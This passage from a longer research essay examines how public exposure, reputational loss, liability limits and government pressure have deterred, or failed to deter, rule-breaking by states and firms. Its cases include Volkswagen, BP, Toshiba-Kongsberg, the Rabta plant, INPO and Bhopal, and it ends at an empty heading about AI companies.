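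Israel is a possible example of this reasoning. In 1969, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would keep quiet about its nuclear weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not violating it, but American officials worried that an openly nuclear Israel would push Arab states to seek weapons of their own. Silence also protected a friendly government, so it is hard to tell how much the Americans were motivated by the rule against spreading nuclear weapons.

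Whether exposing one violator leads to more breaches depends on how many known violators it takes for each of the other governments to abandon the rule too. Suppose one government out of ten is cheating in secret. Of the other nine, one would abandon the rule on learning of a single violator, another on learning of two, a third on learning of three, and so on. Exposing the cheat would then lead all nine to abandon the rule, one after another. But if none of them would abandon it until it knew of at least two violators, the exposure would lead to no further breaches.

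The Financial Action Task Force has publicly named more than a hundred countries and territories for falling short of its standards, yet laws against terrorist financing still spread. This is probably because other governments saw that many countries fell short, but also saw listed countries struggle with foreign banks and then reform. Publicity is more dangerous to a rule when the violator visibly gets away with breaking it, as Iraq did when it used chemical weapons in the 1980s.

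A government that discovers a breach can apply quiet pressure instead of naming the violator, if it has enough influence. Quiet pressure worked on Taiwan in 1988, but private protests over Soviet germ weapons achieved much less and left other countries unaware of a grave danger. If a breach could kill millions of people, only a very large risk of weakening the rule would justify leaving potential victims uninformed.

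### Criticism from rivals

The effect of an accusation also depends on who makes it. Rochelle Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), a study of criticism of human rights abuses, argues that criticism from a rival often provokes defiance. The accused government can present it as an attack on the nation, and its leaders may gain support at home by standing up to it. Criticism from a friendly government is harder to dismiss and threatens a relationship that the accused government values. But friendly governments have more to lose by speaking out, so they criticise less often and more gently, and the governments most willing to name a violator are often the least likely to change its conduct.

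Research on China supports part of this argument. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that Chinese state media chose to report foreign criticism of the country's human rights record when it came from a geopolitical opponent or was especially hostile. He also found evidence that hearing such criticism made citizens less concerned about human rights in China. The government normally censors bad news, so it probably did not expect the criticism it publicised to weaken its support.

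Terman's evidence concerns human rights, where foreign critics usually cannot penalise a government. Pakistan's time on FATF's grey list suggests that a rival's involvement matters less when money is at stake. India pressed for the listing, and its foreign minister later took credit for it. Pakistani politicians complained that FATF had become political, but the government still worked through 34 required reforms, and FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022, after more than four years. Pakistan badly needed foreign loans at the time, and FATF had given it a specific list of tasks, so it could reform without appearing to do India a favour.

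### Making honesty worthwhile

Suppose a government has an accident that breaks a rule. If it reports the accident, it will certainly lose 20 in trade and goodwill. If it hides the accident, there is a 30 per cent chance that others will find out, and it will then lose 50. The expected loss from hiding is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so a selfish government stays quiet. Doubling all the penalties would not help, because the government would then lose 40 by reporting and 30, on average, by hiding.

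One solution is to give credit for self-reporting. If other governments limit the loss from an honest report to 10, the government does better by telling them. For Omicron, this could have meant compensating South Africa for lost tourism, or at least keeping its flights open once it was clear the variant had already spread. The United States has used a similar approach in aviation since the 1970s. The regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who confidentially reports a violation to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent.

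A discount for confessing to a deliberate breach has to be smaller. If the government gained 12 from the breach and lost only 10 by confessing, it could break the rule, confess and come out ahead. If it lost 13 by confessing, the breach would leave it worse off, but confessing would still be better than losing 15 by hiding. If it gained more than 15 from the breach, it would come out ahead even if it hid the breach, and no discount for confessing could deter it.

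Better monitoring helps with both accidents and deliberate breaches. If the chance of discovery in the example rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the expected loss from hiding becomes 25, and the government is better off reporting its accident even without a discount. Swedish detectors forced the Soviet Union to admit to Chernobyl within hours, and air samples revealed CFC-11 emissions that no government had reported. Measurements that scientists in several countries can check are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda than an accusation based on secret intelligence.

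Instruments detect only breaches that leave physical traces, and only where someone has installed them. Spies may uncover other breaches, but their governments are often reluctant to show the evidence because it would reveal how they got it. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson argue that international bodies can help if they can keep such information confidential. A government can then pass its evidence to inspectors, who look for proof that they can publish.

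Countries also need a reason to reform once they have been named. FATF's action plans set out what a government has to do, and removal from the list is the reward. But Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after FATF removed a country, probably because banks that had cut their ties were slow to rebuild them. Morse points to the same problem in Iran, where many companies were unwilling to return even after governments had eased sanctions.

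## How much do firms lose when a breach becomes public?

A company's lost reputation is easier to measure than a government's because investors reprice its shares within hours of bad news. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn for them, so the price falls if they think customers will leave or lenders will charge more. Economists measure that fall with a method called an event study.

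### Measuring a lost reputation

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular company. The researcher therefore uses past prices, often from about the previous year, to estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market:

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *β* measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and *α* is their average daily return apart from market movements. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

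Suppose a company worth $10 billion has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2. On the day a newspaper exposes its misconduct, the market falls 1 per cent and the company's shares fall 6.2 per cent. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points of that, so the abnormal return is −5 per cent, a loss of $500 million. If investors expect the company to pay a $60 million fine, $90 million in compensation and $50 million for clean-up, those payments account for $200 million of the loss. The remaining $300 million is the estimated reputational loss.

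Any mistake in the other figures also changes this remainder. Researchers rarely know what investors expected the company to pay, so they usually use what it eventually paid. If investors in the example had feared legal costs of $400 million, the true reputational loss would be only $100 million. The method also understates the loss when investors already suspected the misconduct, because the share price will have fallen before the news. Some of the remainder may also reflect the expense of new controls or the loss of a profitable practice that broke the rules, rather than distrust.

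### Cheating investors and customers

Companies that falsify their accounts seem to lose far more from distrust than from penalties. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 enforcement actions that American federal authorities began over misreported accounts between 1978 and 2002. More than three-quarters included fraud charges, so most were closer to the deliberate irregularities described earlier than to honest errors. Because cases often lasted years, the researchers added up the abnormal returns on each day when news of a case came out. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value.

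Part of that loss was a correction, because the false accounts had made the shares too expensive. In an example from Karpoff and colleagues, a company has assets of $100 on its books and its shares trade at 1.5 times that, or $150. Managers overstate the assets by $10, and the shares rise to $165. When the overstatement is revealed, the price should fall by $15 even if nobody fines or distrusts the company. They estimated the correction from the largest sum each company wrote off during the enforcement period. The correction made up 24.5 per cent of the total loss, and fines and investors' lawsuits made up another 8.8 per cent. They attributed the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

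Even if the true correction were twice as large, the reputational loss would still be almost five times the legal penalties. The estimate may be too low, since 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, and their later losses don't appear in the data. But companies in that much trouble may have had other problems. If investors learned of those problems on the same days, the estimate would wrongly count the resulting losses as reputational.

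British cases allow a cleaner measurement because, until about 2011, financial regulators there normally announced a case only once, when they had finished it and set the penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 such announcements from 2001 to January 2011. They dropped those about individuals and unlisted companies, and those where a leak or unrelated news might have moved the price, which left 40. Over three days, the companies' shares fell 1.68 per cent more than expected. Subtracting fines and compensation left a reputational loss of 1.41 per cent of market value, which the researchers describe as nearly nine times the fines. It is closer to five times the fines and compensation combined.

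Losses differed sharply depending on who was harmed. In 26 of the cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable products or holding back bad news. These companies lost, on average, 2.31 per cent of their value beyond what they had to pay. In the other 14, the misconduct harmed people who had no dealings with the company, as when a bank neglected its checks against money laundering. The fines in those cases were slightly larger relative to the companies' size, but the shares rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain.

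This makes sense if customers and investors are mainly protecting themselves. People have good reason to expect a bank that misled them to do so again, but they may lose nothing when their bank lets a drug gang launder money. However, 14 cases are too few to rule out a modest loss, and careless paperwork seldom angers people as much as a poisoned river does.

### Harming everyone else

In a larger study, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost market value when news of a pollution breach came out, but by about as much as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they examined 478 breaches between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when a newspaper first reported an allegation. Where the first report came before a settlement, lost reputation made up about a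 fifth of the loss, but this share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages lost more, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and got the same result, then extended it to more recent cases. In those, share prices fell by less, and the reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, so the legal deterrent had probably weakened too. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent.

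Accusations of human rights abuses rarely lead to legal penalties, so a fall in the share price would almost entirely reflect damage to the company's reputation. Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, found no effect on share prices. They had expected investors to react more strongly when the press clearly blamed the company or when campaign groups backed up the accusation.

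For bribery, too, investors seem to worry about the law. In February 2025, President Trump unexpectedly paused new enforcement of the American law against bribing foreign officials. *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) examined 261 companies that had previously faced investigation or enforcement under that law. On the day of the order, their shares rose 0.69 percentage points more than expected, adding about $39 billion to their combined value. Investors had no new reason to trust these companies, so they were presumably reacting to the lower risk of punishment. But investigations also make bribery public, so investors may have expected fewer scandals as well as fewer fines, and the study can't separate the two.

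*Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) studied data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events, including environmental and social controversies. Shares fell by 1 to 1.5 per cent around both kinds of event, and companies lost customers after the controversies. The falls do not show how much of the loss came from damage to reputation and how much from expected legal costs. The companies gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years, and their ratings for social responsibility improved. A company worth $10 billion would lose $100 million in a 1 per cent fall. It could easily afford the $7.4 million in extra donations, which need not help anyone it harmed.

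Staff may object to harm that investors ignore. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes a study of 735 large American companies between 2013 and 2020. The study found that people left their jobs after regulators penalised their employer for harming people other than shareholders. That group includes customers and the staff themselves, so those who left were not necessarily protesting on behalf of strangers. Customers can get used to scandal. Griffith University's *When scandal doesn't hurt enough* reports that customers in Japan punished a company's first scandals but reacted less to later ones.

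Most of the evidence therefore suggests that companies that cheat the people they trade with can lose several times the legal penalty, while those that harm outsiders lose little more than the penalty. This seriously weakens reputation as a protection against catastrophe, because a germ that escaped from a company's laboratory would mostly kill people who had no dealings with the company.

None of these studies covers a disaster on that scale. An ordinary pollution case leaves nearly all of the polluter's customers unharmed, but a pandemic would kill some of the responsible firm's customers, staff and shareholders. The survivors might then react as cheated customers do. Two of the largest corporate scandals of recent decades give some idea of what happens when outsiders suffer serious harm.

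### Volkswagen's deliberate cheating

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during those tests. The breach was deliberate and hidden, and it harmed customers, who had paid for clean cars, and everyone who breathed the fumes.

Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two trading days in 2015, a loss of roughly €25 billion. The reputational loss is the part of that fall not explained by the fines, settlements and repairs investors expected at the time. Volkswagen set aside €6.5 billion for these costs on the second day, and if investors had believed that figure, about €18.5 billion of their loss would have been reputational. By 2020, the company put the total at more than €31 billion, which exceeds the entire fall, but investors did not know that in 2015.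 They probably expected something in between, so the fall in share price alone doesn't show how much they feared losing customers.

Volkswagen did not lose customers for long. It sold more than 10 million vehicles in 2016, more than any other carmaker, and by early 2018 its shares were back above their level before the scandal. Its largest American settlement was worth up to $14.7 billion, including about $10 billion for buying back cars and compensating their owners. Most of the rest was for reducing pollution and promoting electric vehicles. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution from the American cars had caused about 59 early deaths, but nobody could identify the victims, so their families could hardly sue. The legal bill was therefore so large largely because Volkswagen had cheated its customers.

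The Volkswagen emissions scandal also damaged the reputations of companies that had taken no part in the deception. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated that it reduced American buyers' valuation of other German manufacturers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion, and attributed most of the decline to damaged reputation and some to a general move away from diesel.

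These estimates depend on what would have happened without the scandal. BMW's actual American sales fell by about 10 per cent in 2016 and those of Mercedes-Benz hardly changed, so the larger figure assumes that sales would otherwise have grown strongly. If the spillover was close to that size, rival companies have a good reason to watch one another and report cheats. The spillover does less to deter the cheat, because it doesn't pay for its rivals' losses and may even gain if they suffer too.

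### BP and the oil spill

BP's breach in 2010 resulted mainly from carelessness, and most of its victims were outsiders. On 20 April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil leaked from BP's well for 87 days. Fishermen, hotel owners and others along the coast lost income. A federal judge later found BP grossly negligent.

By late June, BP's shares had fallen by more than half, wiping out about $100 billion. The spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion before tax, or about $44 billion after it. On those figures, over half of the June loss looks reputational, but at that point the well was still leaking, BP had suspended its dividend, and some investors feared bankruptcy. By the end of the year, with the well sealed, the shares were down by a little over a quarter, or roughly $50 billion, which was close to the eventual after-tax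 cost. These comparisons are crude because they don't account for changes in the market or the price of oil, but they fit the environmental studies better than the fraud studies.

Drivers reacted mildly to BP's Deepwater Horizon spill. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings found in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (2020) that BP petrol stations sold 4.2 per cent less fuel after the spill and earned 2.9 cents less on each gallon. Prices fell less in places where BP had advertised its environmental record more heavily before the spill. The advertising therefore protected some of BP's reputation without making its wells any safer.

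The two scandals suggest that harming outsiders can be ruinously expensive when courts and regulators make the company pay. Harming customers, in turn, does not always lead to a large loss. General Motors staff knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags. The fault killed more than 100 people, many of them in cars that GM's customers had bought, yet GM's shares fell only 1.8 per cent in the week after it began a recall in 2014. Investors did not yet know how many people had died, and GM's bankruptcy in 2009 seemed likely to protect it from many older claims.

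### The ceiling on a firm's losses

BP could pay for the spill because it was worth about $190 billion when the rig exploded. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt and left most of the bill to its victims or the taxpayer. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, since they can't lose more than they have. The paper's corporate example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

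In his model, safety measures worth *x* reduce the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), which would cause harm *h*. Society does best when the company chooses the *x* that minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But if the company's assets, *y*, are smaller than *h*, and it cares only about its average gains and losses, it minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

It therefore spends too little on safety, and the gap widens as the possible harm grows relative to its assets.

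Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. A pandemic could plausibly do that much harm, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, as much as the company is worth. But the shareholders can lose at most $100 billion if the disaster happens, so their expected loss is only $1 billion.

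A safety measure that halved the risk would spare society $50 billion in expected harm but save shareholders only $500 million. If it cost $800 million, a company that cared only about its own losses would refuse to pay for it. The law can narrow this gap by holding the company liable only if it was negligent. A company that adopted the required measure would then owe nothing, so its shareholders would save the full $1 billion in expected losses, which would justify spending $800 million. Shavell finds that a negligence rule strengthens the incentive in this way in general, but the incentive is still limited by what shareholders stand to lose. If the measure cost $5 billion, the company would still refuse, even though the measure would prevent ten times that much expected harm.

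Shareholders can lose no more than their $100 billion, whether through fines, lawsuits or departing customers. Reputational damage can make a $1 billion fraud several times as expensive for them, but it adds nothing to their losses when the damages alone would bankrupt the company. If there is a 50 per cent chance that investigators never trace the disaster to its source, the expected loss halves to $500 million.

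Small companies have even less to lose. If a start-up worth $1 billion ran the same risk, its expected loss would be only $10 million. A large company can exploit this by putting its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets, or by buying the work from a small supplier. Ringleb and Wiggins found evidence in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that small firms had multiplied in hazardous American industries because companies wanted to avoid liability.

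A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from a $10 trillion disaster than its holding in the company that caused it, so it has a financial reason to demand more caution than that company's other owners would. It would have to use its votes or its influence over the board, because selling its shares would not make the laboratory safer. The small reactions to pollution and human rights abuses give little sign that investors routinely apply such pressure.

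Managers, unlike companies, can also be imprisoned. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison over the emissions fraud. Prison is a direct sanction, and its force doesn't depend on the company's wealth. Pommey (2026) shows that when the people in a firm cannot afford the penalties for an accident, it matters which of them the regulator penalises. In some cases, it is best to penalise only whoever hired the person responsible for safety.

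Compulsory insurance could make companies take more of the harm into account before an accident. Companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. An insurer that had to cover the whole harm would charge dangerous companies more, if it could identify them. It can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it will struggle more to judge how well the plant trains its operators. An insured company that knows this has less reason to train them properly. Also, no insurance company has nearly enough money to cover a $10 trillion disaster.

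## When do governments turn against a firm that endangers the public?

Investors do little to punish a company for harming outsiders, beyond lowering its share price to reflect expected legal costs. Politicians may do much more, because the outsiders include their own voters. In June 1987, the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to bar Toshiba, one of Japan's largest electronics companies, from the American market for two to five years. One of its subsidiaries had sold the Soviet Union machines that could make Soviet submarines quieter, though Toshiba had not cheated its American customers.

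### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1979, a Soviet trade agency began looking for machines that could cut large ship propellers very precisely. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter, and so harder for the US Navy to track. Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by Toshiba, agreed to supply four machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computer controls for about $2 million, according to Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988).

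Japan and Norway both belonged to COCOM, a group of 16 allies that restricted exports of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. Its rules allowed the sale of machines that moved along two axes at once, but these moved along nine. Both companies described a two-axis model in their export papers, and customs officers seldom checked anything else. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984, along with four slightly less advanced ones.

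The breach was deliberate and well hidden, but the people behind it may not have thought it dangerous. Wicken explains that Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and that many European engineers saw COCOM's rules as a way to protect American industry. The sale came to light because a Japanese trader who had helped arrange it wrote to COCOM in December 1985, after losing his job.

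The Japanese government rejected American accusations several times, once relying on information from Toshiba. It opened an investigation only after the story had reached American newspapers, as a CIA officer recalls in *The Toshiba Case* (1990). Toshiba's chairman and president resigned less than a day after the Senate vote (TIME's *Making Amends*), although the company said it had not known about the sale until police raided its subsidiary that May. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

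The Japanese courts were much more lenient. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so prosecutors could charge Toshiba Machine only over the parts and software it supplied afterwards. The court fined the company about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Japanese government had already barred the subsidiary from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives an estimate of more than $100 million for the lost business.

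### How Toshiba escaped the worst

The Senate's ban would have cost Toshiba about $2.5 billion a year in sales. But many American companies sold Toshiba products under their own names or built its parts into theirs. Tektronix, an Oregon electronics firm, could have bought printer motors elsewhere, but not enough memory chips. It lobbied against the ban alongside Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Compaq. Politicians had expected to hear from Japanese lobbyists, but instead heard from employers in their own districts (the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*). Toshiba also paid one law firm $4.3 million for a year's work on the campaign (the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*).

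The same law firm had led Toshiba's internal inquiry, so its assurances that the parent company was innocent deserve some caution. In August 1987, the CIA told officials it had strong but not conclusive evidence that the parent itself had been sending microelectronics technology to eastern Europe since at least 1979. Toshiba denied this, and the Reagan administration said it had no compelling evidence of a violation by the parent.

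Congress settled on much lighter sanctions, which took effect in December 1988 under the White House's *Executive Order 12661* (1988). For three years, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company could not sell goods in the United States, and the federal government could not buy from them or their parent companies, with some exceptions. This threatened about $200 million of Toshiba's sales a year, 8 per cent of the amount the Senate had wanted to put at risk. Toshiba's customers had protected it much as Iraq's usefulness protected Saddam Hussein in the 1980s. A smaller company whose products were easy to replace would have had fewer defenders.

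Even so, Toshiba stood to lose about $600 million in sales over the three years, more than 20 times what the Soviet Union had paid for all eight machines. The loss had little to do with measured harm. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials disagreed on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators also named companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain as suspected violators (the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

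Wicken attributes the fury partly to timing. Americans resented Japan's trade surplus and thought their allies spent too little on defence. Congress was also considering looser export controls, and the Pentagon office that wanted to keep them strict publicised the case to win support. A company considering a similar sale in 1981 could hardly have predicted all this, so fear of such a reaction would not have deterred it much.

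### Making the home government pay

The United States could refuse to buy Toshiba's products, but it could not inspect factories in Japan or arrest managers in Norway. Only the Japanese and Norwegian governments could do that, so the United States pressured them.

Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency visit to Washington in July 1987 and called the Toshiba sale an "unforgivable criminal act". He promised heavier penalties and an increase in export-control staff from 40 to 80 (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Sale 'Criminal,' Japanese Says*, 1987). Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence to five years and gave prosecutors five years to bring a case instead of three.

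Norway had more to fear because it was small and depended on American protection. Its prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, wrote to President Reagan promising a new export law, and its defence minister went to Washington to lobby Congress. The Norwegian authorities closed Kongsberg's trading company. Police went through 10,000 pages and found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974, most of them much less advanced than those in the propeller machines. Wicken thinks the police were so thorough partly to persuade the Americans that Norway could punish the company itself.

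The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions in Congress. The White House (1987) argued that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had a responsibility to fix. But the threat of sanctions probably helped the administration get the reforms it wanted, because Japan and Norway were both trying to prevent the sanctions.

A simple example shows why a government might start to police its exporters after a scandal like this. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that one of its companies will make a dangerous illegal sale, and stricter controls would reduce this to 5 per cent. If half of such sales become public, and the government loses foreign goodwill worth 100 each time, the controls prevent an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 7.5 a year. They are worth having if they cost 5 a year in salaries and lost exports. But if only one sale in five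 becomes public, they prevent an expected loss of just 3, and a selfish government will not adopt them.

A government that fears losing goodwill may also deny that a sale took place, as Japan did at first. West Germany spent longer denying a sale that involved poison gas.

### Imhausen and the plant at Rabta

On 1 January 1989, the New York Times reported that Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, had helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli. Libya said the plant made medicines. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, at first rejected the accusation against the company. Within two weeks, their government acknowledged "serious information" that Imhausen was involved, and in February it sent parliament a report on what it had known.

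In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, a condensed account, the US senator Jesse Helms (1989) counted 24 reports on Libya's chemical weapons from West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, beginning in April 1980. By July 1985, the West German embassy in Moscow had named the chemical firm Imhausen and reported that a state-owned German company was also involved. The United States sent a diplomatic note naming Imhausen in May 1988. Chancellor Kohl was not briefed until October 1988, and Foreign Minister Genscher reportedly did not learn of the note until January 1989.

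Helms concluded that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. He was a harsh critic of America's allies, and had called the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales treason against the free world. His chronology is also less damning than it looks, because its first report of a plant at Rabta dates from June 1987. Several earlier reports concerned a different site, Abu Kammash. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, notes that the BND withdrew its claims about that site in October 1988 after years of doubt. This false alarm may have made the government slower to believe the claims about Rabta, but by then the evidence for them included satellite pictures and the names of companies.

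West Germany had export laws but put little effort into enforcing them. About 80 officials, few with the necessary technical knowledge, had to review some 80,000 licence applications a year. Companies caught exporting weapons illegally often received only short probation terms. Zanders quotes a court that found one of these companies "had been led to believe, by experience", that the government was not very interested in enforcement.

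The affair embarrassed West Germany more than it would have embarrassed most countries, because of Germany's history. Opposition politicians were appalled that Germans might have helped to make gas for use against Israel. Norbert Gansel, a Social Democrat, accused Kohl in parliament of encouraging "the business of death" and severely damaging relations with the United States (Los Angeles Times, 1989). But Kohl kept his office and comfortably won the next election in December 1990, when voters were thinking mainly about reunification.

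Imhausen's owner, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, pleaded guilty in June 1990 to breaking the export law and evading taxes, while still maintaining that the plant was for medicines, and was sentenced to five years in prison. He was reportedly still running his business from his cell (the news agency JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*). A court later sentenced three of his colleagues to between 10 and 16 months (the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*).

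The law changed more slowly. Kohl's government proposed prison terms of up to 15 years for helping to make chemical or biological weapons, and some new export controls took effect in April 1989. But the main bill missed its January 1990 deadline, and Kohl's party and its Bavarian ally wanted shorter terms. The United States refused to relax some restrictions on technology exports, and in March 1990 it released new intelligence about Rabta. Zanders suggests that the German delays may have prompted this. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that German companies had also helped Iraq's weapons programmes. Embarrassed a second time, the German government substantially tightened its laws and penalties (the Los Angeles Times' *German Linked to Libyan Arms Deal*).

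None of this stopped the plant from making mustard gas. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of the gas, which it had made at Rabta.

### Why nuclear operators police one another

Companies may also police each other if they expect the public to blame them all for one company's failure. The American nuclear industry began to do so after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have detected no deaths from it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had other reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for checks and stopped licensing new reactors for about a year.

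Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the nuclear operators' dependence on one another. Most people could not tell a careful operator from a careless one, so another serious accident anywhere might turn them against nuclear power altogether. Germany's response to the Fukushima disaster of 2011 suggests that this fear was reasonable, since it promptly closed eight of its own reactors.

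Suppose 50 operators would each lose 100 if any one of them had a serious accident. One of them could spend 1 a year to reduce its chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. This would save it only 0.1 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. But it would save the other 49 operators 4.9 between them, so they have a good reason to make it spend the money.

The operators still needed a way to share the work of pressing one another to improve, because each would have preferred to leave it to someone else. Before the end of 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they all joined and paid for. INPO sends teams of inspectors, including staff on loan from other operators, to each plant every year or two. It later began to grade the plants, and its president revealed the grades to the operators' chief executives at a private annual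 meeting. A chief executive with a bad grade had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering, and he could not easily put them off with excuses, because they ran nuclear plants themselves. The industry's insurer also took INPO's findings into account.

Embarrassment in front of colleagues did not always change a firm's behaviour. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives left within months. The plant stayed closed for about two years. Rees attributes much of INPO's power to the threat of NRC action, since an operator that ignored its peers could expect the regulator to intervene.

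American reactors became more reliable after INPO's creation. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Both organizations still missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, which must have taken years.

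### Bhopal

The number of victims does not easily explain the contrast with Bhopal. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city. The Indian government has put the deaths at more than 5,000, and other estimates run to 15,000 or more. Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, but most other investigators have blamed poor maintenance and safety equipment that was switched off or out of order.

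Union Carbide's shares fell by more than a quarter within weeks of the Bhopal leak, and it sold its battery and antifreeze businesses to fight off a hostile takeover. But the Indian government, which had demanded about $3 billion, settled in 1989 for $470 million, part of which came from insurers. Union Carbide's shares rose on the news. Indian police had arrested its chairman, Warren Anderson, when he flew to Bhopal after the leak, but released him on bail within hours. He left the country, the United States later refused to extradite him, and he never stood trial. In 2010, an Indian court convicted seven former managers of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary of negligence and sentenced them to two years each.

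The leniency after Bhopal may be partly because it was an accident, whereas Toshiba Machine and Imhausen broke the law on purpose. But Three Mile Island was also an accident, and it transformed the nuclear industry without killing anyone. It probably mattered more that Bhopal's victims were mostly poor and couldn't vote in the United States. In 1986 an American judge sent their lawsuits to India, where courts awarded much smaller sums. The Indian government had made itself the victims' sole legal representative, although state institutions owned part of the company that ran the plant and government inspectors had failed to make the plant safe. A full inquiry would have embarrassed the government as well as Union Carbide.

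India also had little power over the United States, where Union Carbide was based. Japan, Norway and West Germany, by contrast, depended on the United States for their defence, so American anger gave them a reason to act against their own companies. A home government is therefore likely to face political consequences for its companies' conduct only when the injured country has something it needs, and a disaster in a poor country may have very little effect on it.

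American politicians acted after an accident in their own country. In August 1985, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. The following year, Congress passed a law that made companies tell local communities about the dangerous chemicals they stored and released.

The chemical industry also tried to police itself, since Bhopal had damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. In 1988, the main American trade association required its members to join a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. But for years the programme had no outside inspections, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring the code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined.

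## What have AI companies paid for breaking safety rules and promises?

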